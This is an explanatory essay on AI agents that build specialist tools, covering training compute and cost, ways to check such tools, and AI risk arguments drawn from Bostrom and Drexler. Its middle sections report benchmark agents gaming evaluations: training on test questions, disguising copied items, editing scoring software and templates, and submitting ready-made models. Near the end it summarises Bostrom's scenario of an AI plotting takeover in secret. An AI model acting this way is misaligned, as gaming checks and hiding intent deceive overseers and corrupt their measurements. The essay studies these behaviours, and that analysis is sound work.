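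With so few attempts, the quality of each one matters more. Before writing its first full solution, Pro² Agent measures the data, looks for likely obstacles and reads about ways to overcome them. It then tests one change at a time. On the 22 easiest competitions, its first solution earned a medal 57.6% of the time, and the best of its first five did so 66.7% of the time. For a simpler agent that used the same language models but started coding immediately, the figures were 12.1% and 30.3%.

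One carefully prepared solution therefore did better than five quick ones. The comparison matches the number of solutions, not their total cost, so it doesn't settle which approach is better for the same money. Oved and colleagues cite an experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues that fixed the number of tokens. In that experiment, reasoning more about each candidate worked better than generating more candidates, but there was only one task, and both approaches used evolutionary search.

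## How much compute a specialist needs

A small fine-tuning job can finish in minutes on one processor, while training a large protein model from scratch can take months on hundreds of processors. A builder can estimate how much compute a job needs before starting it. Claude Opus 4.5 apparently didn't do this in the run described earlier, in which its first training job timed out.

### Estimating a training run

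For most language models, the compute needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats.

To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation measures training compute, uses this rule for models that apply every weight to every token. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, only the active weights are counted. The rule ignores some work that grows with input length, so it is less accurate for very long texts.

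An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. Real runs fall short of this because the processor often waits for data. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the maximum. The examples here assume 40% and a price of $3 per H100-hour.

Suppose a builder fine-tunes a model with 4 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

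- compute: 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- time: 2.4 × 10¹⁷ / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 607 seconds, or about ten minutes
- cost: about 50 cents.

A specialist that needs 10²⁴ FLOP, such as one with 100 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, takes four million times as much compute:

- time: 10²⁴ / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 700,000 H100-hours
- cost: about $2.1 million.

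One H100 would need 80 years for this, and a thousand would need 29 days. Both estimates cover a single run that works the first time.

### Why real runs often take longer

An agent's small training job may run well below 40% utilisation. Opus 4.5's job would have needed almost 15 hours to make two passes through 203,178 programming examples. At 40% utilisation, an H100 could process about 870 million tokens in that time, or more than 2,000 per example in each pass. Short programming exercises are probably only a few hundred tokens long, so utilisation was probably far below 40%. The agent later used larger batches, which usually helps because the processor does more arithmetic each time it fetches the weights from memory.

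Reinforcement learning is even less efficient, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study of three AI companies, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for ordinary training and at most about 20% for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the 4-billion-weight model makes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens at each of 10,000 questions. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so the total is 8 × (4 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁷) = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is only 11 times the compute of the fine-tuning example, but at 10% utilisation it takes about seven hours instead of ten minutes.

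Training an adapter saves only about a third of the arithmetic, even if the adapter has less than 1% as many weights as the model. The fixed weights still have to process every token and pass corrections back through the network, so training takes about 4ND operations instead of 6ND. To save more memory, some agents also store the fixed weights in 4 bits each. Rank and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 did this in more than half of its training scripts.

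### The cost of well-known specialists

The table lists the estimated training compute for eight published specialists and the fine-tuning example. The last two columns convert each total into H100 time and cost, assuming 40% utilization and $3 per H100-hour as before, so they do not show what the original developers paid.

| Specialist | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost |
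|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (2015) | Outlines cells in microscope images | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.04 | $0.11 |
| Fine-tuned 4-billion-weight model | One narrow text task | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.17 | $0.50 |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | Classifies photographs | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7 | $21 |
| AlphaZero (2017), probably without self-play | Plays board games | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 77 | $230 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | about 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,300 |
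| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasts the weather | about 9 × 10²¹ | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| ESM2-15B (2022) | Models protein sequences | at least 10²² | 7,000 or more | $21,000 or more |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Plays the video game Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10²² | 47,000 | $140,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Models protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | 420,000 | $1.3 million |

The figures for U-Net, ResNet-152, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five come from Epoch AI's database, and those for the two protein sequence models come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast figures are rough calculations that multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and 40% of their maximum speed. DeepMind reported using 128 cores of its third-generation AI chips for about 11 days for AlphaFold 2, and 32 fourth-generation chips for about four weeks for GraphCast.

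Many estimates of training compute are uncertain. Epoch AI considers its best-documented figures accurate to within a factor of 3, but figures based mostly on guesses about hardware and training time could be off by a factor of 31.

The figure for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is probably much too low as a total. The database lists 5,064 processors for it, which could do that much computation in minutes, but AlphaZero trained for hours or days depending on the game. The figure probably covers only the updates to the network. AlphaZero ran the network about 800 times to choose each move in self-play, while training on a position takes about as much compute as running the network three times. If training used each position once, self-play took about 270 times as much compute as the updates. The total would then be around 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $60,000.

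The formula can be checked against the record for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens. For this model, 6ND gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers used 768 A100s, an older type of processor, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If those processors were reserved the whole time, they averaged only about 18% of their maximum speed, and the run took more than twice as many processor-hours as it would have at 40%.

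### What a modest budget buys

Renting an H100 for 333 hours costs about $1,000 and provides about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is more than enough to fine-tune a small model or to train an image model such as U-Net or ResNet-152. The ten hours that PostTrainBench allows would be just enough to train ResNet-152 once. Training AlphaZero would exceed the $1,000 budget once self-play is included, though a version for a simpler game such as Connect Four could cost much less.

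A final training run for AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast would cost thousands of dollars, which a research group could afford but an agent with an ordinary cloud account probably couldn't. That figure leaves out the work of inventing the designs, which DeepMind had to do first. OpenAI Five and xTrimoPGLM-100B would cost far more than a modest budget allows.

Training compute for the largest biology models is also still growing. In an analysis of models up to 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing by a factor of 3.7 per year for protein language models and 2.2 per year for specialised models like AlphaFold. Both estimates are imprecise, and in both cases growth was faster before 2021 or 2022. A builder with a fixed budget will fall further behind the largest specialists unless compute gets cheaper at least as fast as their training compute grows.

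### What the final run leaves out

Developers usually spend most of their compute before the final run. Denain and Wu studied companies that train general models and found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

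If the same shares applied to the specialist that needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole project would cost between $9 million and $22 million instead of $2.1 million. This estimate is rough because the three companies were developing many products at once, and a builder that copies a published method may need far fewer experiments.

Small projects waste compute too. The job that Opus 4.5 had to abandon took up 61% of its session. Searching for a good design can also take far more compute than training one. In 2016, Google used 800 processors to search for neural networks that classify tiny photographs. Epoch AI estimates that this search took 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 220 times as much as training ResNet-152 on a much larger collection of full-sized photographs.

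Generating *synthetic data* can take more compute than training on it. If a model with 100 billion active weights writes the 10 million tokens for the fine-tuning example, it uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, eight times as much as the fine-tuning.

The builder's own tokens also cost money. Rank and colleagues report model fees on PostTrainBench of about $600 to $750 per run for Claude Opus 4.6, $420 for Opus 4.5 and less than $35 for GPT-5.2. A "run" here seems to cover all 28 tasks, since the one Opus 4.5 task they describe in detail cost $4.62. If so, Opus 4.6 cost $21 to $27 per task, almost as much as the processor, which cost up to $30. GPT-5.2 cost about $1 per task and scored 21.4, close to Opus 4.6's 23.2. The most expensive builder, Qwen3 Max, cost $910, and the models it trained scored slightly worse than the untrained ones.

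Evaluation is cheap when a small model answers a few hundred short questions, but expensive when every score requires more training. In the system described earlier, which writes practice environments for robots, the language model costs $15 per run, while the 192 hours of processor time, spent mostly on testing the environments, would cost $576 at $3 an hour.

A builder can't always make up the time lost to a failed run by adding processors. A failed ten-minute job hardly matters, but a failed run on a thousand H100s could waste most of a month. More processors shorten the run, but they spend more of their time exchanging data, which lowers utilisation.

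### Does compute hold builders back?

The argument that compute is a minor obstacle depends mostly on adapting existing models. Meta used at least 10²² FLOP to train ESM2-15B and then released the weights. Training an adapter for it on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a sixteen-thousandth as much, and costs about $1.30. Developers can often take this approach in biology, where most of the sequence models in Epoch AI's 2024 survey had freely downloadable code and weights.

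Recent experiments with agents support this view. The promoter classifier took little time and compute to build because DNABERT-2 already existed. The agents that beat two official models at function calling had ten hours on one H100. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, although it covers a much broader set of skills.

Falling prices used to be part of the same argument, but rents rose during 2026. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports an increase for one-year contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found a price of $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time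 at Amazon's cloud service that month. These are different kinds of rental, so they don't form a single trend, but they show how much the price affects each example:

| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Ten-minute fine-tuning job | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $0.29 | $1.2 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.40 | $1.7 million |
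| Completed transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $0.46 | $1.9 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $0.60 | $2.5 million |
| Prepaid block at Amazon, October 2026 | $5.97 | $1.01 | $4.2 million |

Newer processors don't necessarily make training much cheaper either. *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Older H100 Scarce* (Jeong, 2026) gives September prices of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200. The B200's maximum speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so each dollar buys only about 10% more arithmetic.

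Competition for chips is the main reason for the higher prices. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. By March, according to The Technology Express, providers had no processors left to rent on demand, so even a builder with money might have had to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* also describes Chinese companies struggling to buy Nvidia chips or rent them abroad. A rack of advanced processors that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

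The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute goes to uses other than frontier AI. Small jobs can also run on less powerful chips. The ten-minute job would take about half an hour on an A100, and an adapter for a 4-billion-weight model may fit on a good gaming card.

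The other argument for a compute bottleneck is that a builder needs many experiments to get a good result. Rank and colleagues cite interviews in which AI researchers named compute as a main constraint on automating their work. Denain and Wu's figures also support this argument, since most of the compute went to work other than final runs.

Builders that follow others may need fewer experiments because they can use published methods, data from stronger models and the knowledge that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their figures but consider the evidence inconclusive, because they had only three companies and wide margins of error. MiniMax, which was behind the leading companies, spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

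These experiments matter more when each run is large. For $1,000, a builder could repeat the ten-minute fine-tuning job almost 2,000 times, so it is likely to run out of useful data or ideas before compute. For the specialist that needs 10²⁴ FLOP, ten trial runs at 1% of full size would cost $210,000. Compute is therefore a small obstacle for a builder that can adapt an existing model, but it is often enough to stop one that has to train a large model from scratch.

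## Checking a tool for a skill its builder lacks

When a search or training run ends, the builder still has to find out whether the tool works. If it lacks the skill itself, comparing the tool's answers with its own may not help. On yes-or-no questions, let a be the chance that the tool is right and b the chance that the builder is right. If their mistakes are independent, they give the same answer with probability

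agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A builder that guesses on yes-or-no questions will agree with its promoter classifier half the time, whether the classifier is perfect or useless. A builder that is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect tool on 70% of questions and with a tool that is right 60% of the time on 54%, so it learns only a little from the comparison. If the builder labelled the training data itself, the tool will also copy its mistakes, and high agreement is then very weak evidence that the tool is accurate.

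Other skills, such as circle packing, are much easier to check than to perform.

### Five kinds of check

Capability gaps differ in how anyone can tell a good tool from a bad one:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or exact test | Packing circles, repairing software | A test that doesn't match what people wanted |
| Held-out data | Recognising promoters | Future cases that differ from the test cases |
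| Simulator | Playing a game, controlling a robot | Mistakes in the simulator |
| Slow real-world outcome | Predicting which bridges will need repairs | Faults that appear only after years of use |
| Expert judgement | Writing fiction, building a financial model | Mistakes that look convincing |

Exact tests give the clearest answers, but they can be wrong too. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests in the original SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, could reject correct repairs, and others could fail because of the computer's setup. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI eventually stopped using that version as well.

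Like rare events, slow outcomes leave a builder with few cases to test on. The builder could use old records instead, for example by training the tool on bridge repairs up to 2010 and testing it on later ones. But if the builder is a language model, it may have read about the later repairs. It could then pass that knowledge to the tool through the features it chooses, and the tool would do better on the test than it would at real forecasting.

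When only experts can judge a tool's output, builders often use a language model as a cheaper substitute. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5-mini scores the creative writing and health advice. A tool can learn what such a judge rewards without getting better at the task. Mercor (2026), a company that tests AI models on professional work, found that models sometimes gave several alternative answers where a professional would choose one. The company clarified its tasks and changed its judge model to reduce the effect on scores.

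### What a score on 150 questions shows

In the run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small model that solved 37.3% of 150 programming problems. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a score, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.373 × 0.627 / 150) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 45%. The agent had also tested the untrained model on 20 problems and seen no correct answers, but a model that solves 10% of such problems would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time.

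The agent's previous version had solved 43 of the same 150 problems (28.7%), compared with 56 for the new version. Whether the improvement is likely to be real depends on how many answers changed. If the new version solved 15 problems that the old one had missed, and missed 2 that the old one had solved, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 400 comparisons. If those numbers were 38 and 25, chance would do so about once in eight. A builder should therefore compare two versions question by question as well as by total score.

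Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score, as it does in automated search. Rank and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. If every version had a true solve rate of 35% and their chance errors were independent, then on a 150-problem test the best of three would score about 38% on average, and the best of eight about 40.5%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems.

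### A second test set

The usual remedy is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. The builder trains on the first, compares versions on the second, and scores only the chosen version on the third. If it then revises the tool because that score was low, it needs a new third set.

Cutting the standard error from 4 points to 2 takes about 585 questions instead of 150, and cutting it to 1 takes more than 2,300. A builder with only a few hundred labelled examples therefore has to give up either training data or precision.

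Ideally, someone else keeps the answers to the final test, because even the scores can reveal them. For example, suppose an agent has to predict 20 coin flips and can score its predictions as often as it likes. It can change one prediction at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 20 changes, it will have all 20 right but still be unable to predict the next flip. This is *overfitting to an evaluator*, and it can happen without the agent opening the answer file.

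In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used hidden data to measure how often agents produce such false improvements. They gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the labels were random, so predictions made without the shortcut could do no better than guessing. In another, each training example had an identifier, and the same identifiers appeared in the public test.

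Predicting the fuel use of delivery vans would pose a similar problem. Each van has quirks that weather and load don't explain. If these quirks typically change fuel use by 3 litres per trip and other unexplained factors change it by 1 litre, a tool that uses only weather and load has a typical error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 litres. A tool that looks up each van's past average could get its error close to 1 litre on familiar vans, but the lookup wouldn't help with new ones.

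Prasad and colleagues had two language models judge whether each submitted solution relied on such a shortcut, and on average the judges decided that 57.1% did. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the typical error of these solutions was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the other solutions. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their decisions, but it does show that a solution can perform much worse on the hidden test than on the public one.

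### Testing under changed conditions

The test data has to differ from the training data in the ways that real use will, such as different vans, a later year or another city. A new random sample of trips by the same vans would not expose the lookup. For the promoter classifier, a suitable test might use DNA from chromosomes excluded from the training data.

The form of the questions also matters. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on a general-knowledge test and on school arithmetic. For the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on general knowledge and 19 points higher on arithmetic. When all the models received the same fine-tuning on similar questions, both differences fell to about half a point. The newer models had apparently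 practiced more on that kind of question.

In two other tests, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice. It is legitimate to train a narrow tool on the type of question it is meant to answer. But a builder that will use its tool on differently worded questions should test it on those too.

### Cheating in PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench lets agents practise the type of question but forbids training on the test itself. Rank and colleagues report that the language model judging the runs raised 23 contamination flags against five of the agents added later in the study. This count excludes the function-calling violations by GPT-5.1 Codex Max described earlier, which came from an older group.

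Some agents trained their models directly on the test questions, and one repeated the questions ten times to help its model memorise them. Others copied test questions into data they described as synthetic. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed the names in copied problems but kept their content, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. Agents also used public datasets that contained versions of test questions, possibly without realising it.

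A less clear case was studying a model's mistakes on the test and writing new training examples to correct them. The rules allowed agents to score their models on the test and look at the questions, and learning from mistakes is normal practice. But doing this on the final test makes the score a poor guide to performance on new questions. A second test set would have let the agents work this way without distorting the final score.

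Opus 4.6 performed best, and the judge flagged it 12 times in its 84 runs, out of 23 flags in total. Eight of the 12 flags were on the programming test, which made up only 12 of the model's runs. If each flag was for a different run, the judge flagged two-thirds of the model's programming runs but only 4 of the other 72.

Two other incidents followed long periods of failure. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's ready-made model after its own training attempts had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with a certain commercial model, but did so several hours later. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. Rank and colleagues call such behaviour a warning sign but say it caused no real harm in their controlled setting.

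### How the rules and audits changed

Under the first, simpler instructions, one agent altered the scoring software and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues responded by adding explicit rules and the language-model judge.

This did not catch some agents' edits to the templates that control how the scoring program presents questions to the model. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported on the project's website that they had repeated the affected runs for five agents. The published rules forbid changing the scoring program or the templates. Gemini 3 Pro got a different template another way, by changing the label that identified its model's type, and mentioned this in its final message.

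Dropping the function-calling test in version 1.2 also removed the mislabelled file, a trap that an agent could fall into by accident.

### Do abler agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, 1.6 points behind, and had no flags. Opus 4.6 also had three runs per task, while Kimi K2.5 had one. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5 had less than half the score, but its violations covered four of the seven tests, so they affected at least 4 of its 28 runs, which is also 14%.

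The judge adds more uncertainty. It is instructed to count unclear overlaps with the test as violations, which could produce false alarms. If it misses well-hidden cheating, the most skilled cheats will look honest.

Prasad and colleagues later tested five of the same models, although GPT-5.4's settings may have differed. The last column gives the share of solutions that their judges considered cheating:

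| Agent | PostTrainBench score | PostTrainBench flags | Cheating in BAITBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 12 in 84 runs | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | None | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | No separate count | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 | No separate count | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 | On four of seven tests | 20.8% |

Opus 4.6 again had the highest cheating rate and Kimi the lowest, which fits the suggestion. But Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%. Cheating takes some ability, so a weak agent can look honest because it does little. Sonnet 4.6 cheated more often than two agents that had beaten it on PostTrainBench, and Gemini cheated on the new tasks despite its earlier clean record. Five agents are too few to establish a trend.

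Whether a model exploits weaknesses in scoring may depend more on how developers trained it than on its general ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, exploited such weaknesses substantially more often. But that training also improves reasoning, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of ability from that of a learned habit of pursuing scores.

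### Incentives and instructions

*To Train or To Game*, a blog post drafted with help from ChatGPT, blames the benchmark's design for the cheating. It argues that the agents' only goal was a higher score, that cheating was often the easiest way to get one, and that the penalty came only afterwards. It proposes telling agents about penalties in advance.

The agents' instructions did in fact forbid training on the test, and most agents acknowledged this, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most violations. But the instructions mentioned no penalty, and the actual one was mild, since a flagged run simply received the untrained model's score. Suppose an untrained model scores 10, honest training would raise it to 35, and cheating would raise it to 90. If the judge catches a share d of cheats and resets them to 10, cheating earns an average of

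90 × (1 − d) + 10 × d = 90 − 80d

This is more than 35 unless the judge catches at least 69% of cheats. An agent whose honest attempts have all failed is still at 10, so it gains on average by cheating at any detection rate below 100%. Announcing this penalty would therefore do little to deter a failing agent. Deterring it would take a penalty that leaves a cheat worse off than an agent that submits nothing.

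Clear rules seem to reduce cheating. In a small preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench's programming task with and without four of its prohibitions. They found cheating in none of the four runs with the full rules and in four of the five runs without those four prohibitions. The runs used different models and time limits, so this is only weak evidence.

The main BAITBENCH experiment partly supports both sides of the argument. The standard instructions were to get the lowest error on the public test, with no mention that the tool had to work for new identifiers. Using an average for each familiar identifier can be sensible if the tool will only be used on familiar ones, so calling it cheating is debatable. But when the instructions included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to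 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8 percentage points.

In most of the clear cases, the agents also showed they recognised the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its method in about a third of them but submitted the solution anyway.

An AI that builds a tool for its own use has more reason to want it to work, so it might cheat less. None of these experiments tested that situation, and the AI could still overfit the tool by accident even if it didn't try to cheat.

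### Do independent checks improve the tool?

Asking an agent to check itself has produced little benefit. Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% ended in cheating, compared with 55.6% without the self-review. In an earlier trial on PostTrainBench, asking only for a log of experiments reduced cheating from two runs in three to none in three, but a difference across so few runs could easily be due to chance.

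Separate language-model judges are more useful for finding faults, at least when they have good evidence. The two BAITBENCH judges agreed on 93.6% of decisions, and a third model from an unrelated developer gave similar results. The two agreed least on the task with random labels, where one found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The judges had the hidden test scores, which a builder's own reviewer would not have unless someone had kept a hidden test.

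There is less evidence that checks lead to better tools than that they find faults. A check can improve a tool only if the builder acts on the result. Rodionov's game-playing agents did best when programs compared the agents' simulators with past observations, but a scoring tool barely helped the agents that wrongly relied on an astronomy specialist.

In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes datasets and training settings, but a fixed program prepares the data, keeps test questions out of training, rejects invalid plans and runs the evaluation. A statistical model uses earlier results to choose which proposal to try next. With GPT-5.4 as the builder, the system raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on six of PostTrainBench's tests to 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best competing method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash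 as the builder, it raised Qwen3-4B's score to 53.8, compared with 40.8.

These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the checks rather than the better search. Liu and colleagues also chose the final model by its scores on the target tests, which probably inflated the results slightly. Differences of 13 and 26 points are too large for that alone to explain, but only a test that wasn't used to choose the model would show how well the models do on new questions.

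## What tool building changes in arguments about uneven AI capabilities and risk

Tool building complicates the argument that uneven AI capabilities give people time to prepare for serious harm. Language models are much better at some tasks than at others, and if the skills an AI system needs to cause such harm arrive years apart, people can notice the first and prepare for the next. But a system that can build specialist tools might supply a missing skill long before language models acquire it themselves.

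### The argument from staggered arrival

Suppose language models will become very good at finding flaws in software in two years, and at planning delicate laboratory work in six. Companies then have two years to repair their most important software, and governments have six to tighten controls on laboratory supplies. This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

- dangerous skills arrive at different times
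- people notice each skill by the time it arrives
- the time between arrivals is long enough to prepare for the next skill.

Tool building casts doubt on the first assumption. A system that can't find software flaws itself might train a narrow model that can, then train another for laboratory work. It could gain both skills soon after it learns to build tools.

How soon depends on how long the tools take to make. Let T be the time when language models would acquire a skill natively, meaning without a purpose-made tool. Let t be the time when they become able to build tools, and c the time it takes to build and check a tool for this skill. The skill is then available at

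min(T, t + c)

In this invented example, tool building arrives today and all times are in years:

| Skill | Native arrival (T) | Time to build the tool (c) | Arrival with tool building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tools | 0 | – | 0 |
| Finding software flaws | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning laboratory work | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The software skill arrives 18 months earlier and the laboratory skill arrives when it would have anyway, so the time between them grows from four years to five and a half. Such a difference is plausible because a computer can test a suspected software flaw in seconds, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks.

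### When the delay shrinks

A tool brings a skill forward only if c, the time until AI systems can build tools, is less than T − t, where T is the time until the skill would arrive without the tool and t is the time needed to build the tool. If tool building arrived a year from now, the software skill would be available in 1.5 years, only six months early. If tool building took 18 months or more to arrive, it would make no difference to either skill.

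The building time can also change while people wait. The laboratory tool might take eight years because the system has to run every experiment itself. If a research institute published its own records of such experiments three years from now, and the tool then took only one more year, the skill would arrive after four years instead of six. With c(s) as the building time for a project that starts at time s, the formula becomes

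min(T, the smallest value of s + c(s) for any s from t onwards)

A forecast that treats c as fixed can therefore underestimate the risk. New public datasets and open models may shorten c even if the builder doesn't improve. The promoter classifier, for example, took only minutes to build because DNABERT-2 and the labelled sequences already existed.

Earlier arrival matters most when it leaves too little time for a defence. If companies need a year to repair their software, they would finish a year before the software skill arrives in the original forecast, but six months after it arrives once tools are available. Companies might use tool building to speed up the repairs, and if that cut the work to four months, they would finish two months before the skill arrived. The outcome then depends on who starts first and whether companies install the repairs promptly.

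### Bostrom on one skill leading to others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, which is what it can do without making a tool first, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it can do with tools it makes. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes his comparison of three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks much faster than people, one made up of many smaller minds working together, and one that thinks better. Their direct reach differs because each is suited to different tasks, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually lead to the other two.

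This claim implies that c is finite, but not that it is small. A system that needs a week to build a missing skill has the same indirect reach as one that needs a century, but only the faster system undermines the argument that people will have time to respond.

Bostrom explains why he expects speed in a later chapter on cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification, which includes skill at AI research, is special because a system could use it to create the others. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post on the chapter, quotes Bostrom's phrase "cognitive modules and skills as needed", among which he includes empathy and political acumen.

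This can shorten c repeatedly. Suppose the software tool in the example also helped the system write laboratory simulators, cutting the work on the laboratory tool from eight years to three. The system would then gain the laboratory skill after 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 years instead of six.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI system becomes the main force behind its own improvement and may develop all the superpowers it lacks. It then plans in secret while appearing friendly, and acts openly only when ready. Bostrom therefore disputes two assumptions behind the argument that people will have time to respond. In his scenario, the missing skills arrive close together, and people may not notice them.

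However, by his standard, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The promoter classifiers didn't even match the version researchers trained themselves. A system could still do serious harm with a much weaker skill, so the absence of superpowers doesn't show there is plenty of time.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether more intelligence necessarily brings much more power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that separated humans from other apes and the great power that followed. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. His objection concerns what happens after a system gains a skill, so it would apply even if the system could build every missing skill in a day.

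### Drexler on specialist services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to develop mainly as a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. He argued that progress would be rapid because AI would gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Better AI could then automate more research, without any one system having to rewrite itself.

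Drexler therefore agrees that AI systems could gain missing skills quickly. He warns that systems with a broad range of abilities may emerge relatively fast, including ones that plan and act on their own. But he disputes that all these skills must belong to a single agent with its own long-term goals. A translation service, for example, may need extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but it does not need to be able to train other AI systems. If a separate development service makes the translator, people can test the translator before releasing it.

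He also distinguishes the ability to learn a skill from having the skill. Even a perfectly general learning method needs time, information and computing resources for each skill. In the formula, t marks when a general ability to build tools arrives, and c covers the work that remains for each tool.

The separation between development and use has become less clear since 2019. In the promoter experiment, one agent trained the classifier and used it in the same session. No developer released the classifier as a product, so there was no natural point for someone else to test it. Drexler's arrangement is still possible, but developers have to choose it. For instance, they could let an agent train a model but require a separate system to test the model before the agent runs it.

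Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, warns that people could still misuse specialist services, even though these might be safer and easier to control than a general agent. Drexler also lists misuse as a risk, along with the possibility that someone uses the services to develop a dangerous agent. A service that trains narrow models on request could shorten c for criminals as well as for hospitals.

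There is also an economic reason to doubt that services will remain separate. A business that wants an AI system to earn money with little supervision may prefer an agent that does whatever the job requires, including making its own tools. A collection of services could do the same work, but the business would have to decide which one to use and when.

### Custom models and harder cases

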